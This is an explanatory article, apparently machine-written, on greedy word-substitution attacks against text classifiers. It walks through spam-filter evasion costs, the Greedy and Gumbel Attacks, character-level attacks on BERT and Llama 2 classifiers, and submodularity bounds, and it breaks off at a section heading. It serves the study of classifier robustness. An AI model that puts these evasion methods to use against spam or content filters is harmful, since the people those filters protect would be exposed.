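# Greedy word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the limits of counting changes as the attacker's cost

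## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and the cost of a change

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A greedy word-substitution attack makes a classifier mislabel a text by replacing words one at a time. The attack uses the classifier's output to choose each replacement and stops when the label changes. Researchers use these attacks mainly to find out how easily classifiers fail, and they usually report the attacker's effort as the number of words changed.

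Most classifiers compute scores as well as a label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) represents a neural network's output as a vector with one score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is its confidence in the label. For example, it might score a bad review 0.88 negative and 0.12 positive.

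The classifier under attack is the target classifier, and an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the target classifier mislabels it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker alters only the model's input and leaves the trained model alone. Some attackers know the model's internals (a white-box attack), while others can only send inputs and read the outputs (a black-box attack). Each such request is a query, and a service may answer it with the label alone or with the confidence as well. The confidence is very useful to a greedy attacker because most single-word changes shift it without flipping the label, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell which of those changes helped. Researchers summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of correctly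 classified inputs that the attack turns into errors.

### Why attackers search greedily

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Dull plot, weak acting" a confidence of 0.12 for the positive label, and an attacker wants to raise it above 0.5. Each word has a candidate set, which contains the replacements the attack may use for it. Here each set holds one word: "slow" for "dull", "story" for "plot", "thin" for "weak" and "performances" for "acting". That makes 16 versions of the review, counting the original, which is few enough for the attacker to try them all.

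Trying every version is infeasible for longer texts. Thirty words with three candidate replacements each allow 4^30 versions, about a billion billion. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) faced the same number of possibilities when searching over the features of a Twitter account, and estimated that a full search would take 36 years at one nanosecond per step. A query to a real classifier takes far longer than a nanosecond. Even with a limit of five changes, a hundred-word text with three candidates per word has more than 18 billion versions.

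A greedy attack tries every single change, keeps the one that raises the wrong label's confidence most, and starts again from the altered text. It does not reconsider earlier choices. With invented confidences, the review might go like this:

| Change | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull → slow | 0.30 (best) | in place | in place |
| plot → story | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.53 (best) |
| weak → thin | 0.26 | 0.47 (best) | in place |
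| acting → performances | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

After three rounds and nine queries, the review reads "Slow story, thin acting", and the classifier labels it positive. The full search needs fifteen queries, only six more, but on the hundred-word text it needs billions, while five greedy rounds need at most 1,500.

A greedy attack is fast, but it can miss a smaller set of changes that would work. Suppose that "Dull story, weak performances" scores 0.55. Two changes would be enough, but neither looks promising alone, and the greedy attack never tries the pair because it has already substituted "slow". The count from a greedy attack is therefore an upper bound on the number of changes needed, and sometimes a loose one. Under special conditions, such as submodularity (an extra change adds no more to a larger set of changes than to a smaller one), mathematicians can bound how far a greedy search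 falls short of the best result. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, object to single-path searches for much the same reason, and evolve a population of altered texts instead.

### A count is a cost with one price

Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered one, and p(x′) for the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The count-limited form of the attack is:

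maximise p(x′), subject to: number of changed words ≤ k

The number of changed words is the modification count. The cost-limited form replaces it with a sum of prices:

maximise p(x′), subject to: Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ B, summing over the changed words

Here cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is the cost of replacing the i-th word, the sum is the adversarial cost, and B is the budget. If every replacement has a cost of 1 and B equals k, the second form reduces to the first, so a limit on the number of changed words is a budget that assigns every change the same cost.

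The cost-limited form also applies to tabular data, meaning records made of named features such as an amount, a card type and an age. The cost of a change plainly differs between such features, and these unequal costs are called heterogeneous costs. A modular cost is the sum of a separate cost for each changed feature. Other totals are possible, for instance where two changes cost less together than separately. Neither form guarantees that the altered input could exist. A changed malware file that no longer runs is useless to its author, however few bytes differ, so attacks outside text often allow only feasible examples, which are inputs that could occur in the domain and that the attacker could produce.

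Changing how cost is measured can reverse the ranking of two attacks, even when the classifier and the texts stay the same. "Dull story, weak performances" changes two words and "Slow story, thin acting" changes three, so the first has the lower cost by word count. If cost is instead the number of letters in the new words, the first costs 17 and the second 13. A greedy search would also have to change its rule, since the replacement that raises confidence most may have too high a cost for the gain. A natural substitute is to choose the replacement with the largest rise in confidence per unit of cost.

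### Spam filters and the first price lists

Adding up an attacker's cost feature by feature comes from one of the earliest papers on the subject, *Adversarial Classification* by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), which describes spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing the i-th feature of a message from xᵢ to x′ᵢ has a cost Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ), and the adversary's total cost is the sum of these. The adversary's utility is the gain from a successful attack minus the total cost. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through and makes it only if the gain exceeds the cost. In the paper's example, a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

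Their filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up separate evidence from each word. They tested it under three cost schemes. In the first, the spammer could only add words, at one unit per word. In the second, the cost of an added word grew with its length. In the third, the spammer could swap a word for a synonym from the WordNet dictionary, at one unit per swap. This was already a word-substitution attack in the modern sense. A spam message that passed the filter was worth 20 units to the spammer, equal to the cost of adding 20 words in the first scheme or 200 characters in the second.

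The filter did badly under all three attacks. On a collection with 481 spam messages, it missed 94 before any attack. In the setting with the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, it missed all 481 when every added word counted equally toward the spammer's cost, 477 when added words counted by length, and 408 when the spammer could only swap synonyms. A filter that Dalvi and colleagues built to anticipate the attacks missed 93, 94 and 164, respectively.

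Unequal costs also made the attacker's problem harder to solve. When every added word has the same cost, the best attack on naive Bayes is greedy: add the word that most strongly suggests legitimate email, then the next. This works because naive Bayes sums the evidence from each word, so the attacker never needs to revisit an earlier choice. With arbitrary costs, the problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem, in which items of different size and value must be packed into a limited space. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the evidence scores and solved the rounded version. Planning an attack still took about 500 milliseconds per email when cost depended on word length, compared with less than 5 when every change had the same cost. They assumed these costs and did not measure the actual costs to spammers.

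Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their spammer sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees only which ones it blocks. The cost function compares each message x with the ideal sales pitch xᵃ:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|

The weight aᵢ is the cost of altering feature i. They suggest that removing the product's name should cost more than removing most other words. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest cost at which any message gets past the filter, and it also measures the filter's strength.

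They then set every weight to 1 for much of the work because that case was tractable. For continuous features, they proved that an attacker can come as close as desired to the minimal cost under any positive weights by changing the single feature with the most influence relative to its weight. For features that record whether a word is present or absent, they proved only that, with equal weights, an attacker can find a message at no more than twice the minimal cost after a manageable number of queries. Their experiments on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages also counted each word added or obfuscated as one unit, so the word count was used as a measure of cost from the start.

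### How distance displaced cost

In 2013 two groups independently found that they could construct adversarial examples by following a model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small shifts in the input. One group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, worked largely on malicious PDF files (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2017, first released in 2013). Their attacker maximized the model's confidence in the wrong label, because a defender can stop a sample that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. The attacker had to stay within a maximum distance of the original sample. The other group attacked neural networks that classify images, and later work followed its pattern.

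In attacks on image classifiers, a limit on the distance between the original and altered images keeps the two looking the same to a person. It does not represent a monetary cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Yet many tiny changes, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, can add up to a large change in its output.

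*L_p* distances became the standard way to measure the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three in wide use: L₀, which counts the altered coordinates; L₂, the ordinary straight-line distance; and L∞, the largest change to any one coordinate. It also notes that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) recount how cost formulations largely fell out of use and argue for their return.

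This scheme fits text badly because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "plot" cannot be changed gradually into "story". *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) notes that altering words may change or destroy the meaning of a sentence, and that a reader would then notice. Of the three distances, L₀ carries over most easily. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) defines it for images as the number of modified pixels. Its counterpart for text is the number of modified words. When a text keeps its length, this equals the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) uses this measure for spam. The tester limits the number of altered words and raises the limit step by step to see how fast the filter degrades.

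Researchers still judge attacks by how much they change the text. Singh and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a misclassified text with the fewest modifications and the same meaning, and report the Hamming distance as a percentage of the words. *SEP-Attack* (2026) requires the label to change while a distance between the two texts stays under a preset limit, but gives no prices. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a detector of altered texts against four word-level attacks and calls attacks of this kind the primary practical threat to language systems.

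### Meaning, notice and effort

Biggio and colleagues write that a distance should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the manipulation. Their example is a spammer who can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also starts with effort and then turns to how well a heavily altered message still conveys the spammer's point. A count of changed words can stand for the attacker's effort, the loss of meaning or the chance that somebody notices, and these three may not increase together.

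The number of words changed is at best a rough guide to whether a text keeps its meaning. One substitution turns "The film was never boring" into "The film was always boring", while a long letter may keep its meaning after ten careful synonym substitutions. Most attacks therefore rely partly on allowing only near-synonyms as substitutes to preserve meaning. The method of Singh and colleagues changed just under twice as many words as the two attacks they compared it with, yet scored only slightly lower on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. This is at most suggestive evidence that the number of changes and the loss of meaning are loosely connected, because the similarity measure is itself a language model's estimate.

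The chance that someone notices a change depends on who reads the text and whether they can compare it with the original. Xu and colleagues describe the smallest perturbation as the most unnoticeable one, which is reasonable for a picture that looks identical beside its original. In text, any changed word is visible in a side-by-side comparison. But the recipient of an email normally has no original to compare, and will notice text that reads oddly. One clumsy word can therefore be more noticeable than a dozen ordinary ones. If no human reads the text before the classifier's decision takes effect, it may not matter whether the changes are noticeable.

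The number of changed words looks weakest as a measure of the attacker's effort. When a program chooses the words, the tenth replacement takes hardly more work than the first, and most of the work is in the search. In Lowd and Meek's experiments against their naive Bayes filter, a spammer with a dictionary of 23,000 words needed a median of 23 changed words, and a median of 261,000 test messages to find them. With only the 1,000 most common words to choose from, the spammer changed more words, 34, but sent about 25,000 messages, roughly a tenth as many.

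Attackers outside the laboratory may save effort in other ways. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these without any optimisation, by cropping, masking or blurring images, which takes very little work but changes many pixels.

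## The Greedy Attack: a fixed number of changed words

In the "Dull plot, weak acting" example, the attacker retested every remaining change after each round. This is practical for four words with one candidate each, but not for a 300-word review with hundreds of candidates per word. The Greedy Attack, from *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), reduces the work by choosing which words to change before looking for replacements. The attacker fixes the number of changed words, k, in advance, and this number is the entire budget. The preprint (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) differs from the journal version in one formula, the candidate words and the human test.

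### Choosing positions, then words

The original text x has d words. The method needs a blank token that contributes nothing to the classification, such as the padding that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Putting this token in place of a word masks the word. W′ is the candidate set. Ỹ equals 1 if the target classifier gives the changed text a different label from the original, and 0 otherwise. The ideal attack solves two problems in turn:

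Stage one: maximise P(Ỹ = 1 | x̂, x), where x̂ is x with at most k words masked

Stage two: maximise P(Ỹ = 1 | x̃, x), where x̃ is x̂ with every masked position filled from W′

Solving either problem exactly would again mean testing every combination, so the Greedy Attack scores one change at a time. Let x(i) be the text with only its i-th word masked, and x(i→w) the current text with the word w at position i. The attacker then does the following:

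1. Compute P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)) for every position i, and keep the k positions with the highest values.
2. At each of these positions in turn, insert the word w from W′ that gives the highest P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i→w)).

If Ỹ is taken literally, it is 0 or 1 for any given text, so most positions would tie at 0. A working version needs a graded score, and the obvious choice is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the original label.

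Yang and colleagues justify the first step with a lower bound. Suppose the attacker draws k positions at random, each from the same distribution P(i). If the first draw is position i, the best choice of the other draws does at least as well as drawing i every time, which masks only that one word. The best achievable chance of success is therefore at least

Σ P(i) · P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)), summing over all positions

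They state that this bound is largest when P(i) is proportional to P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)). Strictly, a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the top-scoring position, but the difference doesn't affect the attack, which uses the scores only to rank positions. The preprint makes P(i) proportional to 1 − P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)) instead, which would rank the least important words first. This looks like a sign error, because the preprint's algorithm ranks by P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)), as the journal version does.

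Here are both stages on an invented review, "Warm, funny film with a clever ending". The classifier's confidence in the negative label is 0.05 at first, and the attacker may change two words. Masking each word in turn gives these made-up scores:

| Masked word | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| warm | 0.14 |
| funny | 0.22 (kept) |
| film | 0.06 |
| with | 0.05 |
| a | 0.05 |
| clever | 0.31 (kept) |
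| ending | 0.09 |

The attacker keeps "clever" and "funny", and tries four candidates at each position, starting with the higher-scoring one:

| Candidate | In place of "clever" | Then in place of "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| odd | 0.36 | 0.61 (best) |
| slow | 0.47 (best) | 0.57 |
| flop | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The result is "Warm, odd film with a slow ending", which the classifier labels negative. The attack took 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 queries. Testing every pair of positions with every pair of candidates would take 21 × 16 = 336 queries.

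Masking measures how much the classifier relies on an existing word, not how much damage a new word could do in that position. Suppose "Warm, funny flop with a clever ending" scores 0.56. Changing "film" to "flop" would then be enough, but the attacker never tests it because masking "film" had almost no effect. Repetition causes a similar problem. If a review contains "superb" twice, masking either one leaves the other in place, so both may look unimportant.

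### Counting the queries

Stage one takes one query for each of the d words. Stage two takes one query for each candidate at each of the k chosen positions. The total is

d + k|W′|

where |W′| is the number of candidates. For 300 words, five changes and 500 candidates, this is 300 + 5 × 500 = 2,800 queries. An exhaustive search would have to consider about 2 × 10^10 ways to choose five positions out of 300, and 500^5, or about 3 × 10^13, ways to fill them. That makes about 6 × 10^23 combinations. An attacker who repeated the full search for the best single change in each of five rounds would need 745,000 queries, so ranking the positions only once accounts for a large part of the saving.

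Later researchers have tried to rank words with fewer queries. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method that removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the classifier more, and splits it again until one word is left. Finding the first word in a text of d words takes about 2·log₂(d) queries, or roughly 17 for a 300-word text. On IMDB film reviews, the method found ten influential words in 57 queries on average, against 231 for masking each word in turn. In 583 of 1,000 reviews, however, the ten did not include the word that masking ranked first.

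Savings of this kind matter less for the Greedy Attack with 500 candidates, where stage one accounts for only 300 of the 2,800 queries. They matter more when each word has only a few synonyms. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first find the most influential sentence and then narrow the search within it. Against DistilBERT, a compact language model, this lowered the average number of queries on IMDB reviews from 425 to 362 with almost the same success rate, but raised the share of changed words from 7% to 9%. As with Lowd and Meek's spammer, less searching came with more changed words, so an attacker who wants to limit queries and one who wants to limit changes would prefer different methods.

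### The Gumbel Attack

Attacking all 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set at 2,800 queries each would take 70 million queries. For jobs of this size, Yang and colleagues propose the Gumbel Attack, which replaces the search with two trained neural networks. The first assigns each word in a text a probability of being worth changing, and the second assigns a probability to each possible replacement. Once both networks are trained, the attacker can alter a new text without querying the target classifier.

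Training is awkward because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, and gradients cannot pass through it. The Gumbel trick substitutes a soft choice. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it gives option i a weight

Cᵢ ∝ exp((log pᵢ + εᵢ) / τ)

where εᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a "temperature", here 0.5. Lower temperatures push the weights closer to a choice of a single option. During training, each replacement is a weighted blend of the candidates' word vectors (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the classifier). Small changes in the weights then cause small changes in the classifier's output, and the attacker can follow the gradient.

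Training the Gumbel Attack requires access to the target classifier's gradients, although the journal version lists the method as black-box. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues answer "Yes / No" on this point and explain that an attacker without gradients can train on the Greedy Attack's scores instead. The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method they timed, even including training, but it succeeded less often than the Greedy Attack. The attacker must also choose the number of changes before training.

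### Models, rival attacks and results

Yang and colleagues attacked three classifiers. A convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, labelled IMDB reviews as positive or negative with 90.1% accuracy. An LSTM, a network that reads a text in order, sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 70.8% accuracy. A second convolutional network, which reads single characters, sorted AG's News articles into four topics with 90.1% accuracy. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's original label, whether or not that label was correct.

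Several rival attacks differ from the Greedy Attack mainly in how they pick positions. Saliency attacks are white-box and use the size of the gradient at each word. Delete-1 masks each word in turn and ranks words by the fall in confidence. It comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, in which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words to explain a classifier's decisions, not to attack it. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the most influence on their sentiment models.

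In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) present DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. A word-based classifier looks words up in a fixed vocabulary and treats everything else as "unknown", so changing "Artist" to "Artsit" hides the word from the classifier, while a person can still read it. The attack scores each word by how much the classifier's output changes when the word is replaced with "unknown", added to the words before it, or added to the words after it. A fourth score combines the last two. The attack then edits letters in the highest-ranked words until it reaches a limit on total edit distance. Inserting, deleting or substituting a letter adds 1 to this distance, and swapping two neighbouring letters adds 2.

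With a budget of 30 edits, choosing words by the best of these scores reduced an LSTM's accuracy on the Enron spam collection from 96.4% to 25.8%. Choosing the same number of words at random reduced it only to 67.8%, so most of the drop came from the choice of words. A fixed budget also changes a larger share of a shorter text. Each edit fell on a separate word, so 30 edits changed about 16% of an average Enron email, which has 190 words. The same budget would misspell about three-quarters of an average AG's News text in the same study, which has 40.6 words.

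The Greedy Attack outperformed the other attacks on all three classifiers when each changed the same number of words, but the comparison is not quite even. Delete-1 and the plain saliency attack only blank words out, while the Greedy Attack can insert any word on its list. Since Delete-1 ranks words in nearly the same way as the Greedy Attack's first stage, the gap between the two comes mostly from choosing a replacement. When Yang and colleagues kept changing words in IMDB reviews until the label flipped, Delete-1 needed 18.2 changes on average and the Greedy Attack needed 2.1.

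The character-based classifier did worst, with accuracy no better than random selection after the Greedy Attack changed five characters. Yang and colleagues report that AG's News articles average 278.6 words, but this is probably a character count, since Gao and colleagues report an average of 40.6 words. If so, five changes are just under 2% of the text. In one example, the attack changed "satellite radio" to "satihlhte radio", and the classifier switched its label for a story about the radio host Howard Stern from business news to world news.

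Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, point out that this attack does not update the ranking after a change and cannot insert characters. Their greedy attack, Charmer, does both. On AG's News it fooled BERT, a widely used language model, on 98.5% of texts with 3.7 character edits on average. BERT reads words and word fragments, so changing a few letters can also defeat classifiers that are not character-based. Charmer also fooled a classifier built on the chatbot model Llama 2 on 95.5% of short film-review excerpts, with 2.6 edits on average.

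The kind of edit can matter more than the number. One defence against misspellings held the Charmer attack to a success rate of 0.96% when the attacker had to follow five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of a word alone. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped only the rule that limited edits to lowercase English letters, the rate rose to 98.09%. Language models can also withstand a lot of untargeted noise. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes models that cope with shuffled letters within words and with invisible characters between the visible ones.

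Attacks can only show that some small change fools a classifier, and a defender may want a guarantee that none does. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) compute a minimum accuracy that holds for any character edits up to a given number. For convolutional classifiers on AG's News, they guarantee at least 38.8% accuracy against one edit and 13.9% against two. The true accuracy under attack may be higher.

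### Do readers notice?

For the preprint, Yang and colleagues showed altered texts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used 200 texts per data set on which both the Greedy and the Gumbel Attack had succeeded. Three workers labelled each text, and the majority decided the label. On IMDB reviews altered by the Greedy Attack, the workers' accuracy fell by 10.5%, while the classifier's fell by 75% with two words changed. The 75% appears to describe test reviews in general, whereas the workers saw only reviews that had fooled the classifier. The gap between people and the classifier would probably be wider on identical texts.

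The journal version uses a different test, in which the researchers changed words in each IMDB review until the label flipped. Five workers then judged the changed review positive, negative or neutral, and a neutral majority counted as an error.

| Attack | Average words changed | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.0% |
| Greedy Attack | 2.1 | 84.4% |
| Saliency with chosen replacements | 9.2 | 80.7% |
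| Delete-1 | 18.2 | 77.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 25.8 | 81.6% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the Greedy Attack's good result to how few words it changed. The results for the other attacks only partly support this explanation. DeepWordBug changed the most words, yet its reviews misled the workers less often than those of two attacks that changed fewer. Readers may find it easier to recognize a misspelled word than to fill in a missing one, so the type of change may matter as well as the number.

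The two versions also use different candidate words. In the preprint, the attacker could insert any of the 500 most frequent words. Yang and colleagues saw no need for linguistic restrictions because people "are generally not confused when a few words are perturbed". In the journal version, they allowed only words whose vectors are close to the original word's vector, assuming that such words have similar meanings. Human accuracy fell by less in the second test, 4.6 points, but the smaller drop cannot be attributed to the new candidates alone, because the number of workers, the answer options and the stopping rule also changed.

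The published examples show what a single change can do. Each of these flipped the label on its own, and the first two come from the preprint:

| Change | New label | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| subtle → worst | negative | the phrase stops making sense |
| horrible → excellent | positive | the verdict is reversed |
| loved → beloved | negative | the grammar breaks, but the meaning survives |
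| fantastic → unconvincing | negative | praise for the cast becomes criticism |
| band → cup | sports (from music) | the subject of the question is lost |

All five have a modification count of 1. Replacing "loved" with "beloved" is close to what an adversarial example should be, since any reader can tell what the reviewer meant and the classifier's new label is plainly wrong. But replacing "horrible" with "excellent" makes the sentence call the film excellent, so a classifier that takes this as a sign of approval is not making an obvious mistake. The limit on vector distance did not prevent such reversals in the journal version, as the "unconvincing" example shows. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and reviewers use "fantastic" and "unconvincing" in similar sentences about casts. For this reason, later attacks restrict replacements to synonyms.

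These examples are compatible with the human tests because the workers judged whole reviews. The IMDB reviews in the study average 326 words. If one word changes from "horrible" to "excellent", the rest of the review is still negative, and most people will still call it negative. The tests therefore support the claim of Yang and colleagues that most changes do not confuse people about the overall verdict. Nobody asked the workers whether the altered sentence still meant the same thing or whether the text looked tampered with, though larger human studies have since examined such questions. Each replacement would also affect the verdict more in a short text. In a seven-word review like "Warm, funny film with a clever ending", two replacements are enough to turn an enthusiastic recommendation into a lukewarm one.

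A real attacker would also give up more with one kind of change than with the other. Someone who wants a hostile review to pass as positive loses almost nothing by replacing "loved" with "beloved", but replacing "horrible" with "excellent" removes part of the criticism the review was meant to deliver.

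## Paraphrasing words and sentences under percentage limits

Because a fixed number of changes alters a larger share of a short text than of a long one, some researchers limit the percentage of changed words instead. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) let the attacker replace up to half the words in a text with near-synonyms. In *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) lowered this limit to a fifth, but also let the attacker rewrite whole sentences under a separate limit. They connected such attacks to a 1978 theorem showing that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible result when changes have diminishing returns.

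### Up to half the words

The attack of Kuleshov and colleagues is the full greedy search from the "Dull plot, weak acting" example. The attacker stops when the confidence in the wrong label reaches 0.7 or half the words have changed. Each word has at most 15 candidates, which come from a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together. The altered text x′ must also satisfy two rules:

‖v − v′‖ < 0.2

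|log P(x) − log P(x′)| < 2

Here v is the average of the text's word vectors, and P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. The second rule lets this probability change by a factor of up to about 7.4.

These rules restrict changes less than they appear to. Because v is an average, replacing one word in a 200-word text moves it by only 1/200 of the distance between the two words' vectors. Kuleshov and colleagues also dropped the language-model rule for spam, where many messages were already malformed. In one altered restaurant review, the "second worst" Thai food became the "second largest", and "chewy" meat became "succulent". In a news article, "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama".

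People could still label most of the altered texts correctly. Kuleshov and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 100 randomly sampled texts before and after the attack on an LSTM. The judges' accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on Yelp reviews and from 64% to 58% on real and fake news, but rose from 87% to 93% on email.

The 50% limit is a poor guide to how much the attack changed, since a typical successful attack replaced 10–30% of the words. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the work, reports an average close to 10% and describes the limit as a stopping rule that the attack seldom reached. The confidence threshold for stopping can also vary. A version of the attack in TextAttack, a software library of text attacks, stops when the confidence in the original label falls below 0.7.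 With two labels, that can happen before the label flips.

### Choosing a set of words

Lei and colleagues describe an attack as the choice of a set S of words to change. They define

f(S) = the highest confidence in the wrong label that the attacker can reach by replacing only words in S

so the choice of replacements is already part of f. With a limit of m changes, the attacker's problem is:

maximise f(S), subject to |S| ≤ m

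This is the count-limited attack from before, with m in place of k. It also applies to other inputs made of separate parts, such as program code or web addresses.

Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast general method for it would also solve the subset-sum puzzle. The puzzle is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list, such as 3, 5, 8 and 9, add up to a target, such as 12. In a matching four-word text, each word contributes one of these numbers to a total, and its only replacement contributes 0. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label is highest when the total is exactly 12. The best attack keeps the words worth 3 and 9 and replaces the others, which solves the puzzle. The attacker in this construction may change every word, so the problem is hard even without a limit on the number of changes.

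The problem becomes easy if the classifier is nearly linear. The attacker can then estimate each replacement's effect from the gradient, and the effects add up. The best attack replaces the m words whose substitutions have the largest estimated effects. Gong and colleagues had already proposed an attack of this kind. Lei and colleagues object that the estimates hold only for small changes to a word's vector, while the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart.

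### Why greedy search gets at least 63%

A less demanding assumption is that f is submodular. This means that

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

whenever Y contains every word in X and the word i is in neither. Changing a word then raises the confidence at least as much when the attacker has changed few other words as when the attacker has changed those and more. The theorem also needs f to be monotone, meaning that it never falls when S grows. This is always true here, because the attacker may leave a word in S unchanged.

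Suppose for simplicity that the confidence in the wrong label starts at 0. Let S* be the best set of m words, and A the set that greedy search has chosen so far. The standard proof, which *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) sets out, goes roughly like this:

1. Adding all of S* to A would give a confidence of at least f(S*), because f never falls when the set grows.
2. Because of diminishing returns, adding these words together gains no more than the sum of what each would gain if the attacker added it to A alone.
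3. The separate gains therefore add up to at least f(S*) − f(A). There are at most m of them, so the largest is at least (f(S*) − f(A)) / m.
4. Greedy search takes the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap.

After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the gap remains. That limit is 25% for two changes and 33% for five, and it approaches 1/e, about 37%, as m grows. Greedy search therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible confidence. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof applies only if the search compares the options again after every change, so it does not cover the Greedy Attack of Yang and colleagues, which ranks the positions only once.

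The guarantee covers the increase in the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, and greedy search can meet it without flipping the label. Suppose the best five changes would raise that confidence from 0.02 to 0.70. Greedy search with five changes is guaranteed at least 67% of the increase, which brings the confidence to about 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed to flip the label when there are only two. Finding the fewest changes that flip the label is a different problem, called submodular set cover, and the 63% figure does not apply to it. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that the figure also assumes every change counts equally toward the limit. When changes count unequally, the plain greedy rule needs adjusting.

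### Conditions on the classifier

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two simplified classifiers. One is a convolutional network in which each filter responds to short runs of words, called windows. The network keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text and adds up these maxima with different weights. The theorem has several conditions:

- The windows do not overlap.
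- None of the output weights is negative.
- Every allowed replacement raises the response of every filter or leaves it unchanged.
- The network has no dropout (random switching-off of some units) and no softmax layer, which normally turns raw scores into confidences.

Returns diminish in such a network because it keeps only each filter's strongest response. Once one changed word activates a filter, a second adds only the amount by which its response exceeds the first. But the replacements must raise every filter's response, which is a severe condition. If a replacement were equally likely to raise or lower each of 20 filters' responses, independently, it would raise all 20 about once in a million times.

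The theorem also seems to need a single candidate for each word, because the best candidate for one word can depend on which other words have changed. Take three filters, A, B and C, which all start at 0 and have equal weights. Word 1 can raise both A and B to 2, or it can raise C to 3. Word 2 can raise A to 2, and word 3 can raise B to 2. The best totals are:

| Words the attacker may change | Best total |
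|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |

Adding word 2 to word 1 gains 1, but adding it to words 1 and 3 gains 2, so returns increase. In the experiments, each word had up to 15 candidates.

The other classifier is a recurrent network that reads a text in order and carries a single number h from word to word:

hₜ = φ(w·hₜ₋₁ + the contribution of the current word)

The weight w and the weight on the final output must both be positive. The function φ must be non-decreasing and concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are common choices for φ, but ReLU is not concave, and the other two are concave only for positive inputs. The LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked has 512 hidden units instead of one.

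Leaving out the softmax layer also matters because most attackers maximise confidence, and diminishing returns in the raw score do not guarantee them 63%. Suppose the raw score for the wrong label is 4 below the score for the right one, and each of two changes closes the gap by 2. Confidence in the wrong label rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and then to 0.50, so the second change adds nearly four times as much confidence as the first.

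### Words that only work together

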